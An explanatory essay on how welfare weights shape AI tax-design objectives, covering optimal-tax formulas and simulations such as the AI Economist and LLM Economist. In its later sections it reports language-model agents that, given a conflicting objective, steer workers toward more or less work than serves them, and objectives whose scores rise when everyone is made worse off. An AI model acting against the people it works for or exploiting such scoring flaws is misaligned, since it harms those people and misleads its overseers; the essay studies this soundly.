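# Choosing the social welfare weights for AI systems that design taxes and redistribution

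## What are welfare weights, and why can an AI tax designer not do without them?

A tax-and-transfer system collects money from people according to their incomes, spends part of it on public services and pays part of it out as cash benefits. The tax schedule is the rule that sets the tax owed, or the transfer received, at each income. The marginal tax rate is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person loses to tax and withdrawn benefits. A single parent who earns an extra $100, pays $20 of it in tax and loses $30 in benefits faces a marginal tax rate of 50 percent, even if she still receives more from the state than she pays in.

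Economists treat the design of the schedule as an optimization problem, in a form that goes back to James Mirrlees in 1971. An imagined planner looks for the schedule that scores best on some objective while raising enough revenue. The planner can see what people earn but not what they are able to earn, and knows that people will adjust their work to whatever schedule they face. An AI tax designer is a learning system that does the planner's job, choosing tax and transfer rates to maximize a stated objective, so far almost always in a simulated economy such as the AI Economist. Somebody has to write that objective first, including the welfare weights that settle who should gain at whose expense. A person's welfare weight, written g, is the social value of one more dollar for that person, relative to the average person.

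Redistribution reduces total income because taxes weaken the financial incentive to earn. At a marginal rate of 100 percent, nobody has any such incentive, and there is soon nothing left to share out. If earnings did not respond to taxes, and an extra dollar always did less for someone who already had more, a planner who wanted the greatest total well-being would equalize incomes. Because earnings do respond, the planner needs a way to decide how much total income to give up for more redistribution.

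### The input that no data set contains

The formulas for the best schedule take three inputs, which Piketty and Saez (2013), in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation*, list as the distribution of earnings, the strength of people's responses to taxes, and the welfare weights. The simplest case is a flat tax whose revenue goes back to everyone in equal payments. For that case Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, give the best rate as

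τ = (1 − ḡ) / (1 − ḡ + e)

Here e is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which total income rises when the share of a dollar that people keep rises by one percent. The term ḡ is the average welfare weight, with each person counted in proportion to their income. It falls below one whenever richer people have lower weights.

If e is 0.25, the best rate is 67 percent when ḡ is 0.5, 44 percent when ḡ is 0.8, and zero when ḡ is one. Two designers who chose the first two values of ḡ would recommend rates 23 points apart, even if they shared every tax record in the country and agreed on how people respond. Better data can narrow disputes about incomes or responses but not about the weights, which is why Tuomala and Weinzierl (2020), in *Prioritarianism and Optimal Taxation*, treat normative choices as central to the subject.

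### How a weight comes out of an objective

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's well-being into one number by which to rank policies. Economists usually call a person's well-being "utility" when they write it into such a formula. A common form is

W = G(u₁) + G(u₂) + … + G(uₙ)

where u₁ is the first person's utility and G is a rising curve. One more dollar raises a person's utility by some amount, the marginal utility of money. Each unit of utility then raises W by the slope of G at that person's level, and this slope is the utility weight. Multiply the two and the result is the welfare weight:

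g = (utility weight) × (marginal utility of money)

The last step is to rescale the weights so that they average one. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, which depends only on the ratios between people's weights (Hammitt 2026, *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*).

Under the utilitarian objective, G is a straight line and everyone's utility weight is the same. Welfare weights still fall with income, but only because an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's utility. If G flattens out as utility rises, a gain in well-being also counts for less when it goes to someone better off, a view philosophers call prioritarian. Utilitarians and prioritarians both have to compare the sizes of different people's gains, but prioritarians also have to know who is better off to begin with.

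The usual choice for G is the isoelastic family, also named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, gives the formula:

G(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log u when γ = 1

The single parameter γ measures inequality aversion. The slope of G is u^(−γ), so a person who is twice as well off as another gets half the utility weight when γ is one and a quarter of it when γ is two. At γ = 0 the formula reduces to the plain sum. As γ grows, the worst-off person's weight becomes arbitrarily large relative to everyone else's, and the objective approaches maximin, which depends only on the worst-off person's utility.

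Adler prefers this family because it is the only prioritarian one whose rankings stay the same when the unit of well-being changes. Nebel thinks this advantage is not worth having a formula that fails if anyone's well-being is negative, since some lives may be that bad. Tax modellers often apply the formula directly to income rather than utility, and they face a milder version of this problem, since a household with no income would get an infinite weight.

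### A transfer that leaks

Suppose a reform takes $1 from someone with $100,000 a year and delivers 60 cents to someone with $20,000. The other 40 cents are lost to administration and to earnings that people no longer bother to make. We can estimate that loss from data, but whether the reform is worth it depends on whether the poorer person's welfare weight is more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times the richer person's.

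With the isoelastic formula applied to income, the ratio of the two weights is 5^γ, since one income is five times the other.

| Inequality aversion γ | Value of the poorer person's dollar, in the richer person's dollars | Value of the 60 cents | Verdict on the transfer | Share of joint income worth giving up for full equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $0.60 | Reject | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | $0.90 | Reject | 6% |
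| 0.5 | 2.24 | $1.34 | Approve | 13% |
| 1 | 5.00 | $3.00 | Approve | 25% |
| 2 | 25.00 | $15.00 | Approve | 44% |
| Maximin | No limit | No limit | Approve | 67% |

The reform becomes worth doing once γ rises above about 0.32. At γ = 1 it would be worth doing even if only 21 cents of each dollar arrived, and under maximin any fraction of a cent would be enough.

The last column follows an idea of Atkinson's that Joseph Stiglitz recounts in *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* (2009): measure inequality by how much society would give up to be rid of it. At γ = 1, two equal incomes of about $44,700 are as good as the actual pair, whose average is $60,000. I find that people's intuitions are

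 easier to check against a figure like that than against a bare value of γ.

When one person has five times another's income, a five-to-one ratio of weights in favor of the poorer person can come about in several ways. Well-being may rise with the logarithm of income, with the objective being the plain sum of well-being. Well-being may instead rise in proportion to income, with the objective having an inequality aversion of one. Or well-being may rise with the square root of income, so that a dollar adds 2.24 times as much well-being for the poorer person, and an inequality aversion of one multiplies that by another 2.24. All three lead to the same tax advice, but a utilitarian could accept only the first.

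### Counting every dollar the same

A designer that maximizes total income gets the top row of the table. Setting every g to one is a choice of weights, even though it looks neutral. If an extra dollar raises the utility of the person on $20,000 five times as much as that of the person on $100,000, then equal welfare weights imply a utility weight five times as large on the person with $100,000.

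Cost-benefit analysis usually has this feature, because it adds up what each person would pay for a policy and richer people can pay more. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, cites an example from a review of criminal-justice research in which the method would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. The standard defence, from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is that if the total gain is positive, the winners could in principle compensate the losers, so analysts can leave distribution to a separate discussion. This defence has some force for a bridge or a safety rule but very little for a tax designer, since taxes and transfers are how any compensation would happen.

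Another way to avoid weights is to ask only for Pareto efficient policies, meaning those where no feasible alternative would help one person without hurting another. Economists tried this in the 1930s, but Manski recounts that critics complained it could answer very few questions. The leaky transfer, for example, helps one person and hurts another, so neither the reform nor the status quo is a Pareto improvement over the other. A learning system that has to pick one schedule needs a further criterion.

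### Why nobody can look up the marginal utility of money

Hammitt argues that the marginal utility of money cannot be measured, because choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. If it could be measured, at least half of each welfare weight would be a matter of fact. Suppose someone always prefers more money to less. She would make the same choices among sure sums whether her utility was the logarithm of her income, her income itself, or its square. Yet a dollar at an income of $100,000 would be worth a fifth as much to her as a dollar at $20,000 if her utility was the logarithm, the same if it was her income, and five times as much if it was the square.

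Economists often try to infer how income affects a person's well-being from her choices about risk. If she would just as soon have $44,700 for certain as a coin flip between $20,000 and $100,000, a logarithmic utility function fits her choice. Hammitt calls it logically flawed to infer from this that her well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Her choice shows only that she values the gamble and the sure sum equally. Money might add to her well-being at a constant rate while she simply dislikes risk. Inferences from saving have the same problem, since a person may like a smooth path of spending for its own sake.

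Happiness surveys require a different assumption, that the step from 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale is as large as the step from 8 to 9, and as large for one respondent as for the next. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng is more hopeful about comparing people and proposes doing so using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, but someone still has to judge that this increase is worth the same for everyone.

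Another method starts from something assumed to benefit everyone equally, such as a small cut in the risk of death. If a richer person would pay $500 for it and a poorer person $100, a dollar is worth a fifth as much to the richer person. This estimate depends on the benefit being equal. Economists have also tried to infer this value from existing income taxes, but at best that yields the whole welfare weight, which already includes the value judgement.

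### Adler and Broome on risk

Adler and the philosopher John Broome think that we can learn about well-being from choices under risk after all, given one more axiom. In *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) set out Adler's version in two steps. First, someone evaluating policies should defer to a person's own ranking of gambles over the lives she might lead, out of respect for her autonomy. Second, the evaluator should be neutral about risk to well-being itself, so that a sure level of well-being is exactly as good as an even chance of a bit more or the same amount less. They call this second principle "Bernoulli", after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In the coin-flip example, $44,700 therefore gives a level of well-being exactly halfway between the levels at $20,000 and $100,000. The logarithm then measures her well-being, up to the choice of a zero and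 a unit.

In *Lessons from economics*, Broome concedes that the axiom looks implausible at first. If the good of a day consisted in hours spent on deep problems in philosophy, the axiom would make one hour for certain no better than a coin flip between two hours and none. He also quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 objection that using such a scale for social choices would let the distribution of income be "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling".

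Broome's defence rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the ranking of risky prospects by how good they are for each person obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the ranking by how good they are overall does too. Suppose also that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and equally good overall if it is equally good for everyone. Then overall value is the sum of the utilities that represent the individual rankings. These utilities determine both how a possible gain weighs against a possible loss for one person and how one person's gain weighs against another's loss. If an amount of well-being just is how much it counts in such weighings, there is good reason to think utility measures it. Broome does not think this argument compels anyone to accept its conclusion, but a prioritarian who rejects it needs another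 account of what an amount of well-being is. *Welfare vs. Utility* (Dietrich 2025) offers one, which treats utility as a mixture of welfare and people's attitudes to risk in welfare. On its measure of welfare, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism.

Even with the axiom, an evaluator has to choose a zero and a unit for each kind of preference before comparing two people. Adler suggests picking a low and a high standard of living and judging everyone equally well off at each. Hammitt notes that if two people differ only in their caution about risk, the more cautious one then counts as better off at every income in between. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber would instead equate people's well-being and marginal utility at a single point, such as the poverty line. The more cautious person then counts as worse off everywhere else. Even a tax schedule that involves no risk could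 therefore treat the same person more or less generously depending on how the evaluator scales preferences about risk.

Hammitt concludes that people have to choose the weights by judgement, and suggests approaching them in two ways. One is to ask directly what a dollar is worth at different incomes. The other is to judge separately how income affects well-being and how much a gain in well-being counts at each level, while accepting that no evidence could confirm or refute the first judgement.

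## Which objectives have AI tax designers been given?

Research on AI tax designers largely starts with the AI Economist, which a team at Salesforce and Harvard introduced in 2020. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes the later, fuller version. This version uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. Simulated workers learn how to do well under the taxes they face, while a planner learns which taxes best meet its objective once the workers have adjusted.

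The workers live on a small grid, four or ten at a time. They gather wood and stone, trade them with one another for coins, and build houses. Building a house uses one unit of each material and earns the worker between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes effort. A worker's utility rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with total effort. The less skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build, without being programmed to divide the labour this way.

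Each run covers ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner picks a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points. At the end of the year, the revenue goes back to the workers in equal payments. The planner has data on coins, market prices and last year's incomes but not on skill, so it faces the same problem as Mirrlees's imagined planner. Training the planner and workers together is unstable, because each side keeps changing what the other must respond to. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers for 50 million steps without taxes, then phased taxes in during a further billion steps. The rates were nearly random at first, so that the workers experienced many tax schedules before the planner began to optimize.

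Zheng's team count it as an advantage that the user can give the planner any objective, including one that can't be solved with algebra. They tried two. The first, which they call utilitarian, is a weighted average of the workers' utilities. The second, equality-times-productivity, multiplies total coins by an equality score that runs from zero, when one worker has all the coins, to one, when all workers have the same number.

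### The results, and how they depend on the objective

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that computes marginal rates from the income distribution, the elasticity and a set of welfare weights. The formula's assumptions hold in a simpler economy where 100 workers each make a single choice. There, the planner and the formula produced nearly the same schedule, which is good evidence that the learning works. In the trading economy with four workers, the planner scored over 8 percent higher than the formula on weighted utility and over 12 percent higher on equality-times-productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent.

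The Saez schedule beat the US schedule on weighted utility in every setting, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality-times-productivity, especially with ten workers. The planner's schedules for the two objectives were similar with four workers but differed with ten, where it set lower rates overall when maximizing equality-times-productivity.

Some of the 12 percent gain may arise because the Saez formula used the wrong weights for the equality-times-productivity contest. Zheng and colleagues made its weights inversely proportional to income in both contests and varied only the elasticity, searching for the value that gave the formula its best score. In the equality-times-productivity contest, the formula was therefore maximizing a different objective from the one it was scored on.

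Some of it surely comes from a real weakness in the formula, which assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher rate in the second-highest bracket led the best builder to buy fewer materials. This lowered prices, which reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who earned far too little to be in that bracket. An ordinary regression estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula scored best with a value of about 3.

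### The weights inside equality-times-productivity

Equality-times-productivity seems to contain no welfare weights at all, only a total and a Gini index. The weights are there, though, and a few lines of algebra bring them out. For N people, the equality score is one minus the Gini index times N/(N − 1), a rescaling that makes the score exactly zero when one person has everything. The Gini index adds up the income gaps in all possible pairs of people and divides by N times total income. Multiplying the equality score by total income cancels most of that division and leaves

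score = total income − (sum of the gaps in all pairs) / (N − 1)

Everybody belongs to N − 1 pairs, so total income is itself the sum of both incomes in every pair, divided by N − 1. Two incomes minus the gap between them come to twice the smaller one. So

score = 2 × (sum of the smaller income in every pair) / (N − 1)

Now rank people from r = 1 for the poorest to r = N for the richest. The person with rank r has the smaller income in N − r pairs, so each dollar of theirs enters the score with a weight of

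g = 2(N − r) / (N − 1)

The weights fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest to 0 for the richest, and they average one. Here is the calculation for four people:

| Income | Rank | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 4/3 | 26.7 |
| 30 | 3 | 2/3 | 20 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 160 | | | 66.7 |

Direct calculation gives the same answer. The Gini index is 0.4375, so the equality score is about 0.417, and 0.417 times 160 is 66.7.

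The richest person's weight of zero has odd effects. If that person's income rises from 100 to 1,000 and nobody else's changes, the score stays at 66.7, because the fall in equality exactly cancels the growth in the total. Taking a dollar from the richest person also raises the score if even one cent of it reaches anybody else. That cent can go to the second richest person, whereas under maximin it would have to go to the poorest.

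The weights don't depend on the size of the income gaps. With incomes of 10, 98, 99 and 100 they are the same as before, so a dollar for the person on 98 counts twice as much as a dollar for the person on 99. The objective also favours the poorest people surprisingly little. In a large population a person's weight is twice the share of people who are richer, so it is one at the median and never more than two. Somebody with a tenth of the median income would get ten times the median person's weight under the isoelastic formula with γ = 1, applied to income, but gets at most twice that weight under equality-times-productivity.

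Under these weights, whether the leaky transfer from the previous section, in which 60 cents of each dollar arrived, raises social welfare depends on how many people are between the recipient and the payer in the income ranking. If a fifth of the population is poorer than the recipient and a fifth is richer than the payer, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the transfer easily raises welfare. In a country so polarized that the recipient is at the 45th percentile and the payer at the 55th, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9, and the transfer lowers welfare.

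The economist Amartya Sen proposed a similar objective in 1976, when he adjusted average income for inequality by multiplying it by one minus the Gini index. Sen's version lacks the rescaling, so the richest person has a weight of 1/N. That weight is practically zero in a country of millions, but it is 1/4 in a simulation with four workers.

Neither version includes effort or leisure. Working lowers the simulated workers' own utility, but the planner's score depends only on coins. If everyone works twice as long for one more coin each, the score goes up, even if every worker would prefer the free time. Economists call an objective welfarist if it depends only on people's utilities. Equality-times-productivity is not welfarist, and it can rank a policy that is worse for everybody above one that is better.

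### The objective called utilitarian

Zheng and colleagues call their first objective utilitarian, but it weights each worker's utility by one over the worker's income, so it is more averse to inequality than a plain sum of utilities. If utility is logarithmic and one worker has a fifth of another's coins, an extra coin for the poorer worker counts five times as much as one for the richer worker under the plain sum, and 25 times as much with the income weights.

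In the single-choice economy, the case for redistribution came entirely from the inverse-income weights, which a utilitarian would not accept. Utility there rises linearly with after-tax income, so an unweighted sum would value every dollar equally and the best tax would be no tax. With the weights, the no-tax baseline scored much worse than either the planner or the Saez formula.

It is also unclear which income determines the weights. Zheng and colleagues use income before tax in their main text, but coin holdings, which include transfers, in their methods section. Suppose two workers earn 20 and 100, and taxes leave them with 50 and 70. The lower earner's utility counts five times as much as the other's if the weights are based on pretax income, but 1.4 times as much if they are based on coins. With pretax weights, the lower earner's utility would count more even if taxes had made the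 two equally rich.

An instruction to weight workers by inverse income leaves open how averse to inequality the objective is, because weights based on coins change whenever the tax schedule does. Suppose, for simplicity, that utility is just the number of coins. If the planner holds the weights fixed while considering a small change, a worker with a fifth of another's coins has five times the welfare weight, as with an inequality aversion γ of one. If the planner recomputes the weights after every change, the score becomes the harmonic mean (the number of workers divided by the sum of one over each worker's coins), and the poorer worker has 25 times the welfare weight, as with γ = 2.

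### What goes wrong when low earnings raise the score

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the inverse-income idea but replaced the trained workers and planner with language models. In its main experiments, a hundred simulated workers decide how many hours to work. Each has a short written biography and a skill level based on US census data. The planner proposes changes to the tax brackets, and its later prompts include the resulting welfare scores. The score is the sum of u/z over all workers, where u is utility and z is pretax income.

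At any fixed positive utility, lower earnings raise this score. In a hypothetical large society of identical workers, there is no inequality to correct. Each worker's utility is income minus an effort cost of z²/200, and the government returns all tax revenue in equal payments.

| Flat tax rate | Earnings z | Utility u | u/z | u/z with 20 subtracted from every u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
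| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.5 | 0.95 | −1.05 |

Each rise in the tax makes every worker worse off but improves the score. The last column shows a related problem. Subtracting 20 from everyone's utility changes nobody's behaviour and would not change how a plain sum ranks the three rates, but here it changes the rate with the best score from 90 percent to 50 percent. The AI Economist avoids both problems in this example because its weights always add up to one, so for identical workers its score is the utility they all share.

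In the runs that Karten and colleagues report, tax rates did not move toward 90 percent. In their main test, the planner flattened the four lowest brackets and cut the top rate by five points. Its schedule scored 93 percent higher than the actual US schedule, and one that the researchers found by adjusting the planner's solution scored 114 percent higher. These percentages mean little, since they also depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set. The same is true of the AI Economist's 8 percent gain on weighted utility, which is not comparable with its 12 percent gain on equality times productivity, a score measured in coins.

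The objective in this test counted workers' opinions about taxes as part of their well-being, alongside money and effort. A language model judged from each worker's biography whether the worker was satisfied with the tax policy, and dissatisfaction lowered the worker's utility by a fixed amount. One simulated entrepreneur was satisfied partly because 68 cents of the next dollar remained after tax, above the target of 65. In another variant, the workers vote on who the planner should be.

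### Wealth, logarithms and a change of advice

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave their language-model planner no formula to maximise. Their prompt lists the incomes and wealth of fifty households, recent tax rates, and past figures for productivity and equality. It then asks for tax rates that will build the society the model considers "best for society". The researchers scored the outcome by multiplying equality by productivity. From about the fortieth of 120 simulated months, the planner did better than the Saez formula, the US schedule and no taxes, mainly by keeping equality high. This is limited evidence of the model's own values, because the productivity and equality figures in the prompt come close to revealing how the outcome will be scored.

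TaxAgent measures productivity as households' average wealth. The AI Economist also counted accumulated coins, but its workers had nothing to buy except materials. Households in TaxAgent buy essential goods, so a family lowers the score directly when it spends money and raises it when it saves.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, simulated several governments that compete for mobile capital. Each government maximizes the logarithm of output times one minus a Gini index of income and assets together. The researchers took the logarithm to keep the numbers manageable in training, but it changes the objective a good deal. Suppose the richest of the four people in the earlier example loses 10 and nobody else gains anything. Using the Gini index of income alone, the scores are as follows:

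| Objective | Incomes 10, 20, 30, 100 | Incomes 10, 20, 30, 90 | Effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 160 | 150 | Score falls |
| Total income × (1 − Gini) | 90 | 87.5 | Score falls |
| Equality-times-productivity, as in the AI Economist | 66.7 | 66.7 | No change |
| Logarithm of total income × (1 − Gini) | 2.85 | 2.92 | Score rises |

With the logarithm, the richest person has a negative weight, so burning their money improves the score. The logarithm also makes the trade-off between output and equality depend on the unit of account. Output in these simulations averaged a little over 5 million a year. At an output of 5.2 million and a Gini index of 0.30, lowering the index to 0.29 would offset a 20 percent fall in output, compared with 1.4 percent without the logarithm. If the same output were recorded in millions, as 5.2, the figure with the logarithm would be 2.3 percent.

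Guo and colleagues' new learning method produced an income Gini index of 0.29 with five competing governments, compared with 0.36 or 0.37 for three standard methods. It also produced the lowest output of the four, about 8 percent below the highest. An objective that gives output so little weight would favor this result, even though Guo's team say they aim to balance efficiency and equality.

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) built a simulated economy from US data, training its households on spending surveys and fitting other parts to national statistics. A language model then chose taxes for this economy, either directly or after testing policies in the simulator. When told to maximize GDP, the model generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes with the simulator than without it, and GDP in 2025 was 8.89 percent higher.

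When the language model was told to maximize social welfare, access to the simulator had the opposite effect, leading it to choose higher and more progressive taxes. Welfare in the final year was 34.40 percent higher than when the model decided without the simulator, while GDP was 11.11 percent lower and hours worked were 12.39 percent lower. Both experiments used the same simulator and language model, so the reversal came from the objective. In the basic version of the economic model, household utility rises with consumption and falls with hours worked, so part of the welfare gain probably came from extra leisure, which the equality-times-productivity objective would not have counted.

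### Whether language models follow an objective

Training pushes a reinforcement learner toward its reward, but a language model given an instruction in its prompt may follow it loosely or fall back on its default behavior. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, looked for such defaults in 20 language models. Each model assigned tasks one at a time to 12 smaller models of varying ability. The researchers treated a task as a benefit to its recipient, like an offer of work. Their score multiplies fairness (one minus the Gini index of tasks received) by the group's return (correct answers relative to cost). After each round, the allocating model received the current fairness and return.

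| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model (DeepSeek-V3-0324) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Lowest-scoring model (GPT-5-High) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among those with the best return so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly "utilitarian", meaning that they put total output ahead of equality. The results only partly support this. Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and the rules in the last two rows beat all of them. The rule that pursued output alone got a return of 122, while no model reached 70. The models accepted a lot of inequality and got rather little output for it. One reason was that several of them relied more on the ability rating supplied for each recipient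 than on the recipient's actual results, which looks more like poor judgement than a moral outlook.

The models' choices also shifted with the wording of the prompt. Promising rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by six or seven points. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. Handing out quiz questions to other models is very different from taxing people, but anyone who asks a model for the taxes it considers best, as Wang and colleagues did, may get an answer that depends on details like these.

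Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, study language models that act as agents for workers and decide how much they work, rather than models that design taxes. Standard theory assumes that people choose their own hours, so a worker already at her preferred hours loses almost nothing by working slightly less. A tax that reduces her hours helps her if an agent has signed her up for more work than she wants, but does her further harm if the agent has signed her up for less. The government observes only her income, which can respond to the tax in the same way in both cases. Two economies can therefore have the same incomes, the same responses to taxes and even the same welfare weights, and still differ in whether a reform helps.

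In 4,500 runs, Zhang and colleagues had five language models choose among work options for hypothetical workers. For every option, the models saw the weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet need, fatigue and an overall score. When told to act faithfully for the worker, the models picked the option with the highest score every time. When the researchers added a conflicting objective, Claude mostly stayed with that option, GLM mostly moved toward less work, GPT-mini mostly moved toward more, and Qwen moved in both directions. The models' rankings matched the intended criterion when they could see the score, but much less well when they had to apply a formula, and hardly at all when they had only the raw facts about each option.

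These models were choosing for workers, and none acted as a tax planner. If planners behave similarly, how they receive their objective matters a good deal. The planner in Karten and colleagues' simulation had computed scores to learn from. A planner given only a written formula would have to work out the scores itself and could only guess how the population would react. Somebody else would then have to check that the schedule it chose did well on the formula.

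## How does the best tax schedule change as inequality aversion rises?

As a planner becomes more averse to inequality, the best tax rates rise, but mostly at low and middle incomes. At the top, a utilitarian and a follower of maximin usually recommend the same rate.

### Taxing income when ability is hidden

*An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (Mirrlees, 1971) models a population with the same tastes but different skills, meaning how much each person can produce in an hour. Each person knows the tax schedule and chooses how long to work. The government observes earnings but not skill or hours, so it has to tax a surgeon who works one day a week and a cleaner who works six the same if they earn the same amount.

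A government that could observe skill would do better by charging skilled people a fixed sum. They couldn't reduce it by working less, so it wouldn't weaken their incentive to earn. In Mirrlees's numerical example, a utilitarian government with this power would give everyone the same consumption and require more work from the more skilled, which would leave the most skilled people worst off. An income tax can't make skilled people worse off than unskilled people, because a skilled person can always earn the same income as an unskilled person in less time. With an income tax, the government can only choose how much of the gap in well-being to close.

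### A small change to one bracket

Mirrlees's equations are hard to interpret. Saez (2001), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, reached the same answer by asking what happens when the government slightly raises the marginal rate in one narrow band of income. At the best schedule, the gains and losses from this change must cancel out. Otherwise the government could do better by making the change or its opposite. The version below also makes a simplifying assumption from Diamond (1998), in *Optimal Income Taxation*, that people do not work more to make up for income lost to a tax.

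Suppose 12 people in a town earn between $50,000 and $51,000, and 400 earn more. The government raises the marginal rate in this band from 40 to 41 percent and shares the proceeds equally among everyone.

The 400 people above the band each pay an extra $10 (1 percent of $1,000), which raises $4,000. The tax on their next dollar doesn't change, so they have no reason to earn less. If their average welfare weight is G, the planner values their loss at $4,000 × G.

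The 12 people inside the band used to keep 60 cents of an extra dollar and now keep 59, a fall of 1.67 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25, their earnings fall by about 0.42 percent, or $208 each. The government loses 40 percent of the lost earnings in tax, about $1,000 in total. Working less hardly changes these people's own well-being, since the hours they give up were barely worth working.

The change is worth 4,000 − 4,000G − 1,000 dollars. If G is 0.5, the town has a net gain of $1,000, so the government should raise the rate further. If G is 0.75, the gains and losses cancel, so 40 percent is already the best rate.

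For the general case, let N be the number of people who earn more than z, and let n be the number of people per dollar of income at z (0.012 in the town). If the government raises the rate by a small amount t over a band d dollars wide, then

revenue gained = N × t × d

welfare lost = G × N × t × d

revenue lost = (n × d) × (e × z × t / (1 − T′)) × T′

where T′ is the marginal rate at income z and e is the elasticity of income for people who earn about that much. Setting the first line equal to the sum of the other two, and writing a for n × z / N, gives

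T′ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

which is the form that Saez and Stantcheva use, including for weights that come directly from principles of fairness.

The term a compares the people at z, who earn less if the rate rises, with the people above z, who just pay more. In the town, a is 0.012 × 50,000 / 400 = 1.5. Where a is low, a high rate raises a lot of money and discourages few people.

G is the average welfare weight of everyone who earns more than z, so the best rate for a bracket depends on how much the planner cares about the people above it. A high rate on income between $50,000 and $51,000, for example, collects money from people who earn $60,000 or $6 million.

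All three inputs to the formula may change when the schedule does. For instance, higher taxes on the rich narrow the gaps in after-tax income, which brings a utilitarian's welfare weights closer together. A planner can therefore use the formula to check a schedule but has to find the schedule by repeated calculation or, as the AI Economist does in its single-choice economy, by trial and error.

### The top rate

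At high incomes, *a* hardly varies. *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (Diamond and Saez, 2011) reports that Americans with incomes above about $400,000 a year averaged $1.2 million, three times the threshold. This ratio stays at about three however high the threshold goes, a pattern economists call a Pareto distribution. The ratio equals *a*/(*a* − 1), so *a* is about 1.5.

Diamond and Saez take 0.25 as a mid-range estimate of the elasticity. Gruber and Saez estimated 0.57 for taxpayers with incomes above $100,000, and the figure in the last column is even higher.

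| Average welfare weight of top earners | Best top rate if e = 0.25 | Best top rate if e = 0.57 | Best top rate if e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 54% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 47% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 23% | 16% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two planners who use weights of 0 and 0.25 for top earners will set top tax rates six or seven points apart, whether they both assume an elasticity of 0.25 or 0.57. If they agree on a weight of 0 but one assumes an elasticity of 0.25 and the other 0.57, their rates will be 19 points apart. So among people who think an extra dollar for a millionaire is worth little, the elasticity matters more than the weight. The weight matters more once somebody thinks that dollar is worth nearly as much as a dollar for anyone else.

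Most of the usual objectives fall in the first group. Diamond and Saez compare the average income of the top 1 percent in 2007, $1,364,000, with the median family's $52,700. If the social value of income is logarithmic, a dollar at the top is worth 3.9 percent as much as a dollar in the middle, and counting it lowers the best rate by only about one percentage point. If inequality aversion over income is 0.5, a dollar at the top is worth about 20 percent as much, and the best rate is still 68 percent.

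When Diamond and Saez wrote, the combined top rate in the United States, including state and sales taxes, was about 42.5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25, that rate would be right only if top earners had a welfare weight of 0.72. This weight corresponds to an inequality aversion of about 0.1, and someone with an aversion that low would reject the leaky transfer from the first section. The same rate would also be right for someone who gave top earners no weight but thought the elasticity was 0.9.

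The elasticity also depends partly on policy. Diamond and Saez note that the study that estimated an elasticity of 0.57 found only 0.17 for income before deductions, even among top earners, so much of the response came from people claiming more deductions rather than earning less. If the government removed the deductions and the elasticity fell to 0.17, the revenue-maximizing top rate would rise from 54 to 80 percent. An AI tax designer that treated the elasticity as fixed would overlook this effect of removing deductions.

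The best top rate also depends on whether people who lose income to a tax work more to make up for it. Diamond's simplification assumes they don't. Saez gives figures for a = 2, a welfare weight of zero, and an elasticity of 0.5 excluding this extra work. The best top rate is 50 percent if nobody works more for this reason, and 67 percent if the extra work is enough to keep total earnings at the top unchanged when rates rise. Raising the welfare weight to 0.25 lowers both rates by seven percentage points.

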